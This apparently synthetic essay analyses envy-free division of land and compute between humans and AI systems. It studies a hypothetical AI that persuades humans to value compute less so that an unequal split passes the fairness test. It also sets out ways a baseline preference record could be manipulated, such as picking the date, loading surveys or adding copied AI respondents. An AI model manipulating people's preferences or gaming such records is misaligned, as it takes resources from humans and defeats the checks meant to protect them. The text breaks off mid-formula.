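# Judging Fair Shares by Preferences Held Before AI Influence

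## Why a fairness test based on preferences can be passed by changing the preferences

One of the most widely used criteria for dividing resources fairly is envy-freeness. A division is envy-free when each party, by its own preferences, values its share at least as much as any other party's. Most of the literature on fair division is about people, but the criterion requires only that each party can rank the shares. It could therefore also apply to a division between humans and AI systems, if AI systems come to own resources such as land or computing power. However, an AI that talks to people may also be able to change how they rank the shares. A division that the humans would once have rejected can then pass the test even though the shares are the same.

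### Envy-freeness and what it takes as given

Write Xᵢ for the share of party i, and uᵢ(X) for the value that party i puts on a share X. A division is envy-free if

uᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(Xⱼ) for all i and j.

Each party's inequality compares two shares by that party's own values. The human judges both shares by human values and the AI judges both by its own, so nobody has to compare one party's satisfaction with the other's. The utility numbers only record an order of preference. *Fair Allocation Rules* (Thomson, 2007), a survey of the field, states explicitly that the theory rests on preferences alone and that the size of the numbers means nothing.

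The physicist George Gamow and Marvin Stern posed the problem in a 1958 book of puzzles, where people share out brandy and each has a private opinion about which glass holds the most. Duncan Foley brought the criterion into economics in 1967. Thomson found an earlier discussion, from 1953, by the economist Jan Tinbergen, who credited it to conversations with the physicist Ehrenfest. In *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, Varian (1974) reserved the word "fair" for divisions that are both envy-free and efficient, meaning that no other division would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Foley had offered his definition tentatively because he saw that a very wide range of divisions will pass where tastes differ greatly, a weakness that matters more if one of the parties can make tastes differ.

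Foley's criterion shares an assumption with the wider theory of collective choice. In the social theorist Jon Elster's (1986) summary of that theory, the parties arrive with preferences that do not change during the process, and the options before them have no causal effect on what they want. This simplification is harmless when siblings divide an estate over a weekend, but not when one party can alter another's preferences and stands to gain from doing so.

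### Land and compute

Suppose there are 100 units of land and 100 units of compute, the processing power that AI systems run on. The human gets 60 units of land and no compute. The AI gets the other 40 units of land and all the compute. The human values land at 1 per unit and compute at w per unit. They therefore value their own share at 60 and the AI's share at 40 + 100w.

At w = 1 the human compares 60 with 140 and envies the AI. Now suppose that the AI spends some months persuading the human that compute is of little use to a person, and w falls to 0.1. The human compares 60 with 50, and the envy is gone. The verdict changes where 40 + 100w equals 60, which is at w = 0.2. (Let the AI value land and compute equally throughout. It then compares 140 with 60 and never envies the human.)

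The AI's gain from the change is the compute it no longer has to hand over. If the human keeps 60 units of land, the AI has to hand over at least 50 − 10/w units of compute to remove the human's envy, as long as w is above 0.2.

| Human's value for compute (w) | Human's share, as the human values it | AI's share, as the human values it | Verdict | Compute the AI must hand over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
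| 1 | 60 | 140 | envy | 40 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 90 | envy | 30 |
| 0.25 | 60 | 65 | envy | 10 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 60 | no envy | 0 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 50 | no envy | 0 |

Persuasion that lowers w from 1 to 0.2 therefore saves the AI 40 units of compute, and lowering w further gives it a margin of safety.

Varian's added requirement of efficiency does not solve the problem. Once w is 0.1, the human would give up at most 0.1 units of land for a unit of compute, while the AI would want a full unit of land, so no trade suits both. The division is therefore efficient as well as envy-free, which makes it "fair" in Varian's sense. Thomson describes a related test with the same weakness, a lower bound under which each party must like its share at least as much as an equal split of everything. For the human, that means comparing 60 with 50 + 50w, so the share passes when w is 0.2 or lower, the same threshold as before.

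### How far the loophole goes

Persuading the human to care less about one good relative to another cannot make every division pass the test. If the human gets 45 units of land and no compute, and the AI gets 55 units of land and 100 units of compute, the human will envy the AI's share whatever positive values they place on land and compute, because the AI has more of both. To remove that envy, an influencer would have to make the human satiated, with no wish for more than 45 units of land, or indifferent to the goods altogether.

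Thomson's general rule is that if every party always prefers more of any good, every envy-free division satisfies "no-domination". No-domination means that no party receives at least as much of every good as some other party and more of at least one. An outsider can check this by counting, without knowing anyone's preferences, so influencing those preferences cannot change the result.

In the example, this sets a minimum for the human's share. A human with no compute needs at least 50 + 50w units of land to be free of envy. That requirement falls towards 50 as w shrinks towards zero, but never below it. An AI that can change only the relative value of the two goods can therefore persuade the human to accept no compute and just over half the land.

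No-domination offers some protection, but not much, and Thomson calls it a very weak requirement. The original division of 60 land against 40 land and all the compute satisfies it at every value of w, including w = 1, where the human strongly envies the AI. With more kinds of goods it is even weaker, because one party can hold nearly everything and still satisfy it by leaving the other slightly more of one good.

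### Changing a preference is different from misreporting it

Economists who study fair division have long worried about lying, because someone who misstates their preferences to a division procedure can sometimes get a better result. Chatbots have made this easier. *When AI Democratizes Exploitation* (Verma and Unnikrishnan, 2025) demonstrates this with Spliddit, a website that splits rent among flatmates and guarantees an envy-free result if everyone reports truthfully. In the paper's example, five flatmates share a rent of $36. Asked one plain-language question, the chatbot Claude Opus 4.1 produced a scheme in which three of them each exaggerate the value of one of the three best rooms, shutting the other two flatmates out of those rooms.

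The result is envy-free by the reported figures but not by the honest ones. One of the schemers honestly values the best room at $10 and the worst at $5, but pays $9.20 for the best while someone else has the worst for $3.20, so the schemer would gain by swapping. This is a small demonstration from a website's demo page, but it shows how lying differs from a real change in preferences, because the liar's true preferences remain and so does the envy. A designer can respond with procedures that reward honesty, or look at what people choose when they have no reason to pretend.

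Neither response addresses the land-and-compute case. A human who values compute at 1 but reports 0.1 still envies the AI, whereas a human whose value has really fallen to 0.1 reports it truthfully and envies nobody. We will call the second human's condition engineered contentment, which means being satisfied with a small share because another party changed what one wants.

### Engineered contentment and sour grapes

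Elster described a closely related philosophical problem in *Sour grapes* (2016; first published in 1983), using the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. He used the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that form in this way, by adjusting to what a person believes is possible. He was criticising utilitarianism, the view that a policy is right if it best satisfies people's wants. A utilitarian sees no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes, since the fox does not want them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he is convinced that he will never eat them. Elster concluded that it is difficult to defend the fox's exclusion by citing a preference that the exclusion itself produced.

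The preface to Elster's *Sour Grapes* describes the extreme case, in which people's preferences adapt without limit. Whatever anyone does will then satisfy them, so the instruction to satisfy preferences gives no guidance. Envy-freeness gives no guidance in this case either, because if the parties' preferences adapt completely, every division is envy-free, including one in which a single party has everything.

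Elster's mechanism works without the person's awareness. He distinguished it from what he called character planning, where people recognise the limits on their options and deliberately shape their wants to fit. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, thought that Elster never drew this distinction properly. He pointed out that hunger and the wish for sleep also arise without conscious planning and nobody thinks them suspect, so being unconscious cannot be the whole defect. He proposed that adaptation involves covert influence, meaning an influence whose explanation the person is necessarily unaware of, and that people have not independently decided on preferences formed this way.

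Engineered contentment differs from sour grapes in that another agent changes the person's wants, and the change comes before the small share. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because he couldn't reach them, without anyone influencing him. In the land-and-compute case, the compute may still be up for division when the AI starts talking, and the human gets a small share because their wants have changed. A closer precedent comes from the literature on power. In *Power over the Minds of Others*, Baumann and Cramer ask why people so often support arrangements that disadvantage them. Their answer is a form of social power in which one agent shapes another's will in a way that suits the first but not the second. This mechanism can also work together with sour grapes. An AI might only convince people that they will never get compute, and they would then stop wanting it without further influence.

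Elster's objection applies here too, and is if anything stronger, because the party that gains from the division also created the preference that is supposed to justify it. But unlike in Elster's case, we can't assume the change was for the worse. Compute may really be of little use to the human, and the AI may have explained this honestly and well. The inequality has the same result whether w fell because of a lie or a good argument, so the definition of envy-freeness can't distinguish the two cases.

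### Evidence that AI can move choices about who gets what

This problem matters only if AI can influence people's views about distribution. An early study found weak evidence that it can. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) asked people to decide which of two patients should receive a donor kidney. One patient would live longer with the transplant, and the other had more dependent children. The participants also read what an AI had supposedly concluded about their values, for example that they cared a lot about life expectancy. In fact, the researchers used no AI and assigned these statements at random.

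In the first of three studies, 91 people made ten choices, read the statement and then made the same ten choices again in a different order. Their choices barely changed. The researchers suspected that people had already settled on a rule, so in the second study, 322 people read the statement before making any choices. Those told that they cared more about life expectancy favoured the patient expected to live longer in 56% of choices, against 45% in a control group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The opposite statement, about dependants, had no reliable effect. In the third study, with 369 people, the life-expectancy statement produced 45% against 40% (p = 0.15). When the researchers attributed the same statement to "expert psychologists", the figure rose to 60%, a clear difference. The studies are therefore better evidence that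 people defer to experts than that they defer to AI, and testing a single made-up sentence reveals little about the influence of a system that can hold a conversation.

The evidence from 2026 is much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader without being told whether it was a person or an AI, and rated the position again. Ordinary members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points and elite competitive debaters by 8.3, relative to a control group that chatted about something non-political. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap.

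Forcing the AI to write messages as short and as slowly as a human's did close the gap. Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes mainly from volume, since the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation and the restricted one about 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. So for someone under pressure to change how much they value compute, their own sense of having learned something is poor protection.

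The fourth experiment comes closest to a question of shares. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some talked to Claude Opus 4.6 and others to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, people gave 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI. The median conversation lasted ten minutes.

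The donation experiment is limited evidence about engineered contentment. People gave up more of their own money because an AI had talked to them, so the AI changed a real choice about who gets what. But it may not have changed their preferences, since someone who learns that a donation does more good than they had thought may give more with the same values. The AI was also asking on behalf of a charity, and the stake was one pound. Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and they detected no effect on a new decision to give about four and a half months after the donation experiment.

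This evidence falls far short of showing that AI can lower a person's value for compute from 1 to 0.1 and keep it there. But the decay is only limited reassurance, for two reasons. First, if the parties judge a division once and then bind themselves to it, the influence only has to last until the judgement, and a person who started at w = 0.25 needs to shift only slightly. Second, the participants had at most a few short conversations with an unfamiliar persuader, whereas people who use AI systems talk to them repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect.

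### Candidate standards

A judge of the land-and-compute division can choose among several standards. One is the human's current preferences, whatever shaped them. By that standard w is 0.1 and the division is fair. A snapshot baseline uses the preferences the human held at a fixed date before contact with AI. By that standard w is 1 and the human envies the AI. A counterfactual baseline uses the preferences the human would hold now if AI had not influenced them. In that case w might still be 1, or it might have drifted to 0.15 for reasons unconnected with AI, and then the same division passes. The remaining standards use no baseline and rely for protection on rules about how a preference came about or, like no-domination, on the goods themselves.

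## Judging shares by what people wanted before AI contact

A snapshot baseline uses only the preferences people held on a fixed date. This is meant to stop an AI from passing the envy test by persuading people to change their preferences.

### The rule and the case for it

Call the chosen date "date 0" and write uᵢ⁰ for the utility that human i held on that date. A division passes the snapshot rule if

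uᵢ⁰(Xᵢ) ≥ uᵢ⁰(Xⱼ) for every human i and every other party j,

and if no AI envies anyone by its own preferences. In the land-and-compute example, w therefore stays at 1. If the human keeps 60 units of land, the AI has to hand over 40 units of compute, and no amount of persuasion lowers that figure.

The main argument for the rule is that an AI cannot change what people wanted in the past, so it cannot do better on the test by influencing what they want after date 0. The party that gains from the division also does not set the standard for judging it. This answers Elster's complaint about the fox, because nobody can defend a small share by citing a preference that the holder of the large share produced.

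The judge also doesn't need a theory of manipulation. A judge who accepted current preferences except those shaped by bad influence would have to tell honest argument from trickery, and participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Under the snapshot rule, the judge disregards the effects of both argument and trickery. This makes the rule simple to administer, but it also excludes preferences that people changed because of good arguments.

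This version of the rule combines ideas from discussions of advertising in economics, dementia in medical ethics, and changing preferences in AI research. None of these discussions is about dividing resources between humans and AI systems.

### Advertising and the tastes that came before it

Economists usually measure a consumer's gain from a purchase as the difference between the most the person would have paid and what they did pay. If an advertisement makes people want the product more, their gain is larger when measured by their tastes after the advertisement than by their tastes before it.

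In *Advertising and Welfare*, Dixit and Norman (1978) studied whether firms advertise too much when advertising changes tastes. They compared outcomes using one fixed set of tastes, but did not commit to the tastes people had before the advertising. They found that the market produces too much of this kind of advertising even when judged by the tastes people have afterwards, and even if the firm's extra profits count as a benefit to society.

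For example, suppose a monopolist makes a product for $2 a unit. Before its campaign, it can sell q units at a price of 10 − q dollars, and it earns most by selling 4 units at $6. The campaign raises that price to 12 − q dollars, so the firm now earns most by selling 5 units at $7. Profit, excluding the campaign's cost, rises from $16 to $25, so the firm will pay up to $9 for the campaign.

Society gains much less than $9. The campaign leads the firm to make one more unit, which costs $2. That unit is worth $5.50 by the earlier tastes, a net gain of $3.50, and $7.50 by the later tastes, a net gain of $5.50. The rest of the firm's $9 came from consumers, mainly through the extra dollar they paid for each of the 4 units they were already buying.

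| Cost of the campaign | Does the firm run it? | Worthwhile by earlier tastes? | Worthwhile by later tastes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | yes | yes | yes |
| $4.50 | yes | no | yes |
| $7 | yes | no | no |

Under both standards, the change in welfare from a very small advertising campaign is roughly the rise in profit minus the price increase multiplied by the number of units already sold. Dixit and Norman could therefore criticise advertising without deciding which tastes were the real ones.

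In the land-and-compute division, the change in w is large and the two standards lead to opposite verdicts, so a judge has to choose between them. Dixit and Norman's work is a good precedent for holding one standard fixed while comparing outcomes, but it doesn't justify preferring the earlier standard to the later one.

Fisher and McGowan (1979), in a comment also titled *Advertising and Welfare*, objected to how Dixit and Norman's model treats advertising. According to Alston, Chalfant and Piggott (1997), in *Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, the objection was that Dixit and Norman had overstated their results by leaving advertising out of the things people can get satisfaction from. If people value a product more when they have seen it advertised, they may be consuming the advertisement alongside the product, in which case their tastes never changed.

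Dixit and Norman largely accepted that this was the point at issue. In their 1979 reply, as Alston and colleagues report it, they said the dispute was about whether people have preferences about advertising or whether advertising only changes their preferences about goods. They suspected that some economists would choose the first view once they saw the implications of the second. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy later defended the first view, under which the ordinary measures of welfare apply again.

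The same objection applies to the snapshot rule. Suppose the human's satisfaction depends on land, compute and their past conversations with the AI, and the conversations reduce their need for compute, much as cookery lessons reduce the need for restaurants. The human then has a single preference that never changes, which w = 1 describes before the conversations and w = 0.1 describes afterwards. A judge who insists on w = 1 is valuing the shares as if the conversations had never happened, not protecting an original preference from interference. People's choices are unlikely to show whether the preference itself changed, since demand for compute falls either way.

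Shapiro (1980), another comment titled *Advertising and Welfare*, found a further gap in Dixit and Norman's argument, which assumed that goods were already held by the people who would value them most under the later tastes. With more than one consumer, that may not be true, and advertising can then bring a gain by moving goods to people who have come to value them more. Similarly, an AI that talks to millions of people will not change all their preferences in the same direction. If one person loses interest in compute and a neighbour gains it, a transfer between them may benefit both, but a judge who uses only their date-0 preferences cannot count that benefit.

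### Earlier wishes in dementia care

The advertising literature does not settle why an earlier preference should take priority over a later one. Medical ethicists have debated this question in cases where a person's settled wishes conflict with what they seem to want after developing dementia.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known case for following a person's earlier wishes in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he knew. Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still well, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she became demented. If she then caught pneumonia, her doctors would have to choose between following the document and treating a patient who was evidently enjoying her life. Dworkin thought they should follow the document.

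Dworkin distinguished two kinds of interest. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as enjoying food or music. Critical interests concern what makes a life good as a whole, such as raising children well or keeping one's independence, and a person can fail in them without feeling any worse. Dworkin held that Margo can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, but the critical interests she formed earlier remain hers because it is still her life. Her earlier decision stays in force because she has not made a new one while she had the capacity to do so.

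Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their lives a coherent shape. She also pointed out that people who write these documents often know little about life with dementia and, unlike competent patients, cannot reconsider when the time comes. It is also unclear why the earlier person should govern the later one when dementia has broken most of the psychological links between them. Dresser wanted decisions to give much more weight to the patient as they are now and to what they experience.

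In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska agreed with Dworkin that values matter more than passing desires, but denied that having values requires a grasp of one's whole life. On her account, a person values something if they think they could be mistaken about its worth, or if their sense of their own worth depends on it. Many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things in this sense after their memory has badly declined. She concluded that these patients still have a claim to respect for their present values, and that carers should help them act on those values.

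Dworkin's argument would favour the snapshot rule only if the AI's influence had damaged the person's capacity to decide, and most persuasion does not do that. On his view, an earlier decision binds because the later person has lost that capacity, and a competent change of mind would cancel it. A human who came to value compute less during conversations with an AI can normally still reflect on their life as a whole, so their present view takes precedence by both Dworkin's standard and Jaworska's.

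In her document, Margo also made a decision about what should happen to her later. A record that somebody valued compute at 1 in a given year doesn't include such a decision, since people can want something without wanting to be bound by that wish in future. The case that the rule respects people's autonomy would be stronger if they had chosen, on date 0, to have their shares judged by the wishes they held then.

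However, the AI case includes a danger that the dementia debate mostly lacks. In the land-and-compute case, the party that changed the human's preference also gets the compute, whereas nobody gave Margo Alzheimer's disease to profit from her new contentment. This gives a judge a reason to distrust the later preference even if the human is perfectly competent, but ignoring it permanently would require a stronger reason.

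### What happens when a system optimises for initial preferences

AI researchers have studied this kind of standard as an objective for AI systems. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person as being in one of several "cognitive states". A state θ covers everything that affects how the person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function R_θ, which scores the AI's actions, and those actions can move the person from one state to another.

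Under the "initial reward" objective, the AI chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

Σₜ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the AI's action, sₜ₊₁ is the situation that results, and θ₀ is the state the person started in. Every step is scored by the starting state, including steps after the person has changed. The appeal is the same as that of the snapshot rule: if later preferences don't count, the AI should have no reason to influence them. Carroll and colleagues argue that this reasoning is wrong and describe three failures.

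They call one of these "reward lock-in". In their example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob never wants to see them in his natural state, but he always does once influenced. If the AI learns his preferences while he is in his natural state, the initial-reward objective protects him. If it learns them after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the best policy under that objective is to keep him one. If Bob recovered, the AI would draw him back in, against his wishes at the time. Periodically relearning his preferences may not help, because a person who is locked in may ask for more of the same.

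The objective can also push people away from their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Judged by his initial preferences, the best policy is to turn him into a poet, even though he would then hate poetry and no longer want to be a poet.

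Derek's case also illustrates the remaining failure, that later satisfaction can be arbitrarily low. The AI keeps encouraging him to write, and he scores each step at −10 by his current preferences. The objective doesn't limit how low this score can go, because his current scores never enter the sum.

These failures carry over to the snapshot rule to different degrees, because a judge who tests a division is not steering anyone towards a higher score. The standard is still frozen, so a person's later change of mind doesn't affect the verdict. The test therefore gives the AI no reason to push a changed person back to their old preferences. Derek's failure depends on an AI acting on him to raise a score, which doesn't happen when a judge compares two finished shares. It could reappear in a weaker form if the goods themselves change people. For example, someone might receive 40 units of compute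 because of what they wanted on date 0 and learn to dislike it by using it.

The snapshot rule can still approve a division that leaves the human with low satisfaction and strong envy of the AI's share. If the human gets all 100 units of compute and the AI gets all 100 units of land, the division passes because the human values each share at 100 at the date-0 value of w = 1. If w later falls to 0.1, the human values their own share at 10 and the AI's at 100. As w falls further, the value of the human's share approaches zero, and the division still passes.

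### When both parties prefer the division that fails

The opposite error is at least as serious. Suppose w has fallen from 1 to 0.1 for good reasons, leaving aside how anyone would establish this. Perhaps the human tried a good deal of compute and found it of little use. The AI again values both goods at 1. Each pair in the table gives the value a party puts on its own share, then the value it puts on the other party's share.

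| Division | Human on date 0 (w = 1) | Human now (w = 0.1) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: 60 land. AI: 40 land, 100 compute | 60, 140 | 60, 50 | 140, 60 |
| Even split: 50 land and 50 compute each | 100, 100 | 55, 55 | 100, 100 |
| Human: 100 land. AI: 100 compute | 100, 100 | 100, 10 | 100, 100 |

The original division fails under the snapshot rule, and the even split passes. But the human now values the original share at 60 and an even split at 55, while the AI gets 140 under the original division and 100 under an even split. A judge who replaces the original division with an even split therefore makes both parties worse off by their own present standards, to satisfy a preference that nobody still holds.

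A defender of the rule can answer that there are alternatives besides an even split. If the human takes all the land and the AI takes all the compute, neither envies the other's share under the old preferences or the new ones, and the human does much better than under the original division. The AI does worse, but a party has no general right to the division that suits it best. In this example, then, the damage comes from choosing poorly among the divisions the rule allows.

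That answer isn't always available. Suppose the human had valued compute at 2 on date 0, twice as much as the AI does, but now values it at 0.1. The human is free of envy on date 0 only if their land plus twice their compute is at least 150. The AI is free of envy only if the human's land and compute total no more than 100. Together, these conditions require the human to have at least 50 units of compute and no more than 50 of land. Every division that passes therefore leaves the human with compute they hardly want and the AI with land it would willingly trade for that compute.

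The parties might trade afterwards. Starting from the even split, with w = 0.1, the AI could offer 10 units of land for the human's 50 units of compute. Both would accept, and they would end up with the division that the judge had refused, in which the human has 60 units of land and the AI has 40 units of land and all the compute.

Anyone who adopts the rule therefore has to decide whether it applies only to the initial division or also to later trades. If trade is free, the AI can again gain by persuading the human. At w = 1 the human would want at least 50 units of land for the 50 units of compute, but at w = 0.1 they would accept anything above 5, so an AI that changes their mind before bargaining can give up nearly 45 fewer units of land. Banning the trade, or allowing it only when the human's date-0 preferences approve, prevents this, but it also stops a person who has learned something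 from acting on it. Even under free trade, the human has property to bargain with, which they would lack if the AI persuaded them before any division.

### Choosing the date, the record and who may revise it

The cutoff date can be personal or common to everyone. A personal date, just before each individual's first contact with AI, fits the purpose best, but people may not know when that was. Carroll and colleagues note that recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see, can already shift preferences. Many people would not think of using these systems as contact with AI. A common date, such as the day before a particular system's release, is easier to administer, but some people's preferences will already have changed by then.

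As Bob's case shows, a snapshot taken after influence has begun preserves the effects of that influence. If earlier systems had already lowered the human's value for compute from 1 to 0.5 by date 0, the AI would have to hand over 30 units of compute instead of 40, and the rule would treat the lower value as the human's authentic view. Choosing an earlier date reduces this risk, but the record then describes a world further removed from the present, so a judge can learn less from it about new goods and nothing about people born later.

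The record can describe individuals or a population. An individual record lets each person judge by their own preferences, as envy-freeness requires. A population record would assign everyone a typical value, such as the median. If the median is w = 1, the judge would reject a share of 60 units of land for a person who has always valued compute at 0.1, even though that person never envied the AI and no AI ever influenced them. The judge would also approve a share of 100 units of land and no compute for someone who has always valued compute at 2, although that person values it at 100 and the AI's share at 200. A population record is still useful where no individual record exists, but a division that passes when judged by the median can leave many people envious.

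A designer must also choose how much of a person's outlook to freeze. If the human valued compute at 1 only because they were wrong about what it does, a record of that value preserves the mistake. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to count a change in beliefs about the world as a change in what the person wants, and suggest that a designer could score outcomes by correct beliefs. A snapshot could likewise keep the person's aims from date 0 and update the facts. But somebody then has to certify the facts, and the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments seemed to persuade largely by making many factual claims, so the update would again expose the person's valuation to the AI's most effective method of persuasion.

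Revision presents the same trade-off over time. If nobody may revise the record, lock-in is complete. If people may revise their own entries whenever they like, the rule in effect tests current preferences, because an AI can persuade the human to make the revision. Allowing revisions only at fixed intervals slows this down but doesn't prevent it. An AI that lowers w by 0.2 before each revision will have brought it from 1 to 0.2 by the fourth, and the original division then passes.

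An independent body could hear requests to revise preferences and approve changes that resulted from the person's own reflection. But it would have to judge which changes those were, and the snapshot rule was meant to avoid that judgement. Its members would also need protection from the AI's influence, since persuading a small panel may be easier than persuading a population.

### Shaping the record before it closes

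The claim that later influence cannot alter the standard is true only of influence after date 0. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute examines a related problem, how someone could manipulate an AI system that is supposed to follow society's combined values. He sorts the forms of manipulation by three decisions that the designers of any such system must make: whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. He does not discuss dated records, but anyone who compiles one faces the first two decisions, and a population record also requires the third.

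The most obvious tactic is to change what people want before the recording date. If a government announces that it will record preferences next January, every party with a stake has until then to campaign. The record would preserve opinions at their most distorted, even if the distortion faded by March.

Choosing a date that has already passed defeats this tactic but allows another. Whoever picks the date can look at what people wanted at various times and choose the date that suits them. A year in which few people had any use for compute would give a low w, and the AI's developer could defend that year as safely free of AI influence. Baum describes the general pattern, in which a designer can choose one of several ethically defensible designs for an indefensible reason. Outsiders would find this hard to prove, because the stated justification may be sound.

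Measuring preferences creates more opportunities for manipulation. Baum's examples include loaded survey questions and limits on the answers people can give. A survey that asks how much compute people "need for daily tasks" will probably produce a lower figure than one that asks what share of the world's compute they would want to own. Hackers could alter the stored answers, and outsiders could deceive or pressure the people who run the survey.

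A party can also influence who appears in the record. Baum gives examples from the history of elections, such as voter suppression and telling opponents the wrong polling day. In his most extreme case, an actor kills everyone with rival values, so a system designed to follow the values of everyone currently alive adopts the killer's. A snapshot taken before the killings would still contain the victims' values, but it would not protect against exclusions that happened before it was taken. If AI systems can enter the record as members of the population, Baum's warning about copying also applies, because a developer could create as many like-minded respondents as it wanted.

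Humans also have reasons to distort the record. Baum counts tactical voting, in which people misstate their views to get a better result, as a form of manipulation. If people know that the record will later determine their shares, someone who values compute at 1 might report 2. If the human has 60 units of land, this raises the compute the AI must hand over from 40 units to 45. Using choices that people made before anyone had thought of the rule would remove this incentive, but those choices served other purposes and may be poor evidence of how people would value a share of compute.

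## Judging shares by what people would have wanted without AI

Like a snapshot, a counterfactual baseline excludes whatever an AI has persuaded people to want, but it includes changes in their preferences that would have happened anyway.

### The rule and the case for it

Write uᵢᶜ for the utility that human i would have today without AI's influence. A division passes the counterfactual rule if

uᵢᶜ(Xᵢ) ≥ uᵢᶜ(Xⱼ) for every human i and every other party j,

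and if no AI envies anyone by its own preferences.

In the land-and-compute example, whether the original division passes depends on what w would have become without the AI's persuasion. If w would have drifted to 0.5, the human would value their own share at 60 and the AI's at 90, so the division fails and the AI has to hand over 30 units of compute. If w would have drifted to 0.15, the human would value the shares at 60 and 55, so the division passes, although a judge using a snapshot from date 0 would reject it.

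The main argument for the rule is that people change whether or not they meet an AI. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence for this from psychology, economics and sociology. Values differ between generations in ways that correlate with how economically secure people were. Adolescents care more about novelty and their peers' approval, and older people more about close relationships. People also often come to like an option more after choosing it. A snapshot excludes all these changes along with the AI's influence, so after thirty years a judge would be dividing land among sixty-year-olds by what they wanted at thirty. The counterfactual rule also covers people born after AI arrived, who have no earlier preferences to record.

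The rule keeps the snapshot's main protection, because an AI that lowers w from 0.5 to 0.1 still has to hand over 30 units. The drawback is that nobody can observe what people would have wanted without AI, whereas a snapshot records something they once wanted.

### What "without AI" could mean

The phrase "without AI" has at least three meanings, and they can give different verdicts on the same division.

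The narrowest meaning of "without AI" is that one particular system does nothing from some date onwards. Carroll and colleagues use this meaning in their 2024 paper, where they measure influence against an "inaction policy", under which the system always takes an action that does nothing. They call the resulting path of a person's preferences the "natural reward evolution". This inactive-system baseline keeps every influence from before the chosen date. If that date is the day of the judgement, the baseline is the person's current preferences and protects nobody. If it is the day of the system's release, the baseline excludes that system's influence but keeps that of every other system.

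Removing one system's influence while keeping that of the others creates a loophole. Suppose two companies' systems both talk to the human, and either alone would have lowered w to 0.1. Each company can truthfully claim that w would have been 0.1 without its system, so neither has to hand over any compute.

A no-contact baseline closes this loophole by using what the person would want if they alone had never dealt with any AI. But their friends, employer and newspapers would still have had contact with AI, so an AI could lower this baseline by persuading the people around them. Some indirect effects would be hard to call manipulation. If everyone else uses compute to find work and file their taxes, a person who has never spoken to an AI may want more compute too.

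A no-AI baseline removes AI from society altogether, along with these indirect effects. However, much of compute's usefulness comes from the AI that runs on it. People in a world without AI might therefore care little about compute, and their preferences would then be a poor guide to its value in this world.

The table applies all three baselines to one person, using invented numbers. This person's interest in compute would have stayed fairly high because other people used it, but in a world without AI they would have had few uses for it.

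| Baseline | w | Human's share, as the human values it | AI's share, as the human values it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This AI does nothing from today | 0.1 | 60 | 50 | no envy |
| The person has no contact with AI, but others do | 0.5 | 60 | 90 | envy |
| Society has no AI | 0.15 | 60 | 55 | no envy |

Removing more of AI's influence doesn't always protect the human better. In this case the no-AI baseline removes the most influence, yet the AI keeps all its compute. A judge concerned about persuasion might prefer a mixed baseline, in which AI exists and compute has its present uses, but no AI talks to people about what to want.

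### Uninfluenced and idealised preferences

A preference that AI hasn't influenced can still be a bad one. Someone who has never encountered an AI may value compute at 1 because they are wrong about what it does. Philosophers have often proposed using what a person would want if they were better informed and more reflective instead. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", for example, is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The philosopher Roderick Firth imagined an ideal observer who knows everything.

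Carroll and colleagues treat such idealised preferences as a separate objective, in which a designer picks one set of preferences as correct. They doubt anyone could obtain these preferences in practice, since nobody can put a real person into the required state of mind.

The idealised value can be higher or lower than the uninfluenced one. If honest conversations with an AI corrected the person's mistake and w fell from 1 to 0.1, the idealised value may be 0.1, while the uninfluenced value, which the counterfactual rule uses, is still 1. The only argument for using that value is that the party who gains from the division did not produce the preference behind it. An idealised baseline would take account of what people have learned, but somebody would have to decide what a better-informed person would want, and an AI with a stake in the answer could try to influence that decision.

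### Weighing many possible preferences

A person's life without AI could have gone in many ways, so the baseline is really a range of possible preferences with a probability for each. Carroll and colleagues build this into an objective for AI systems that they call "natural shifts reward". The AI chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

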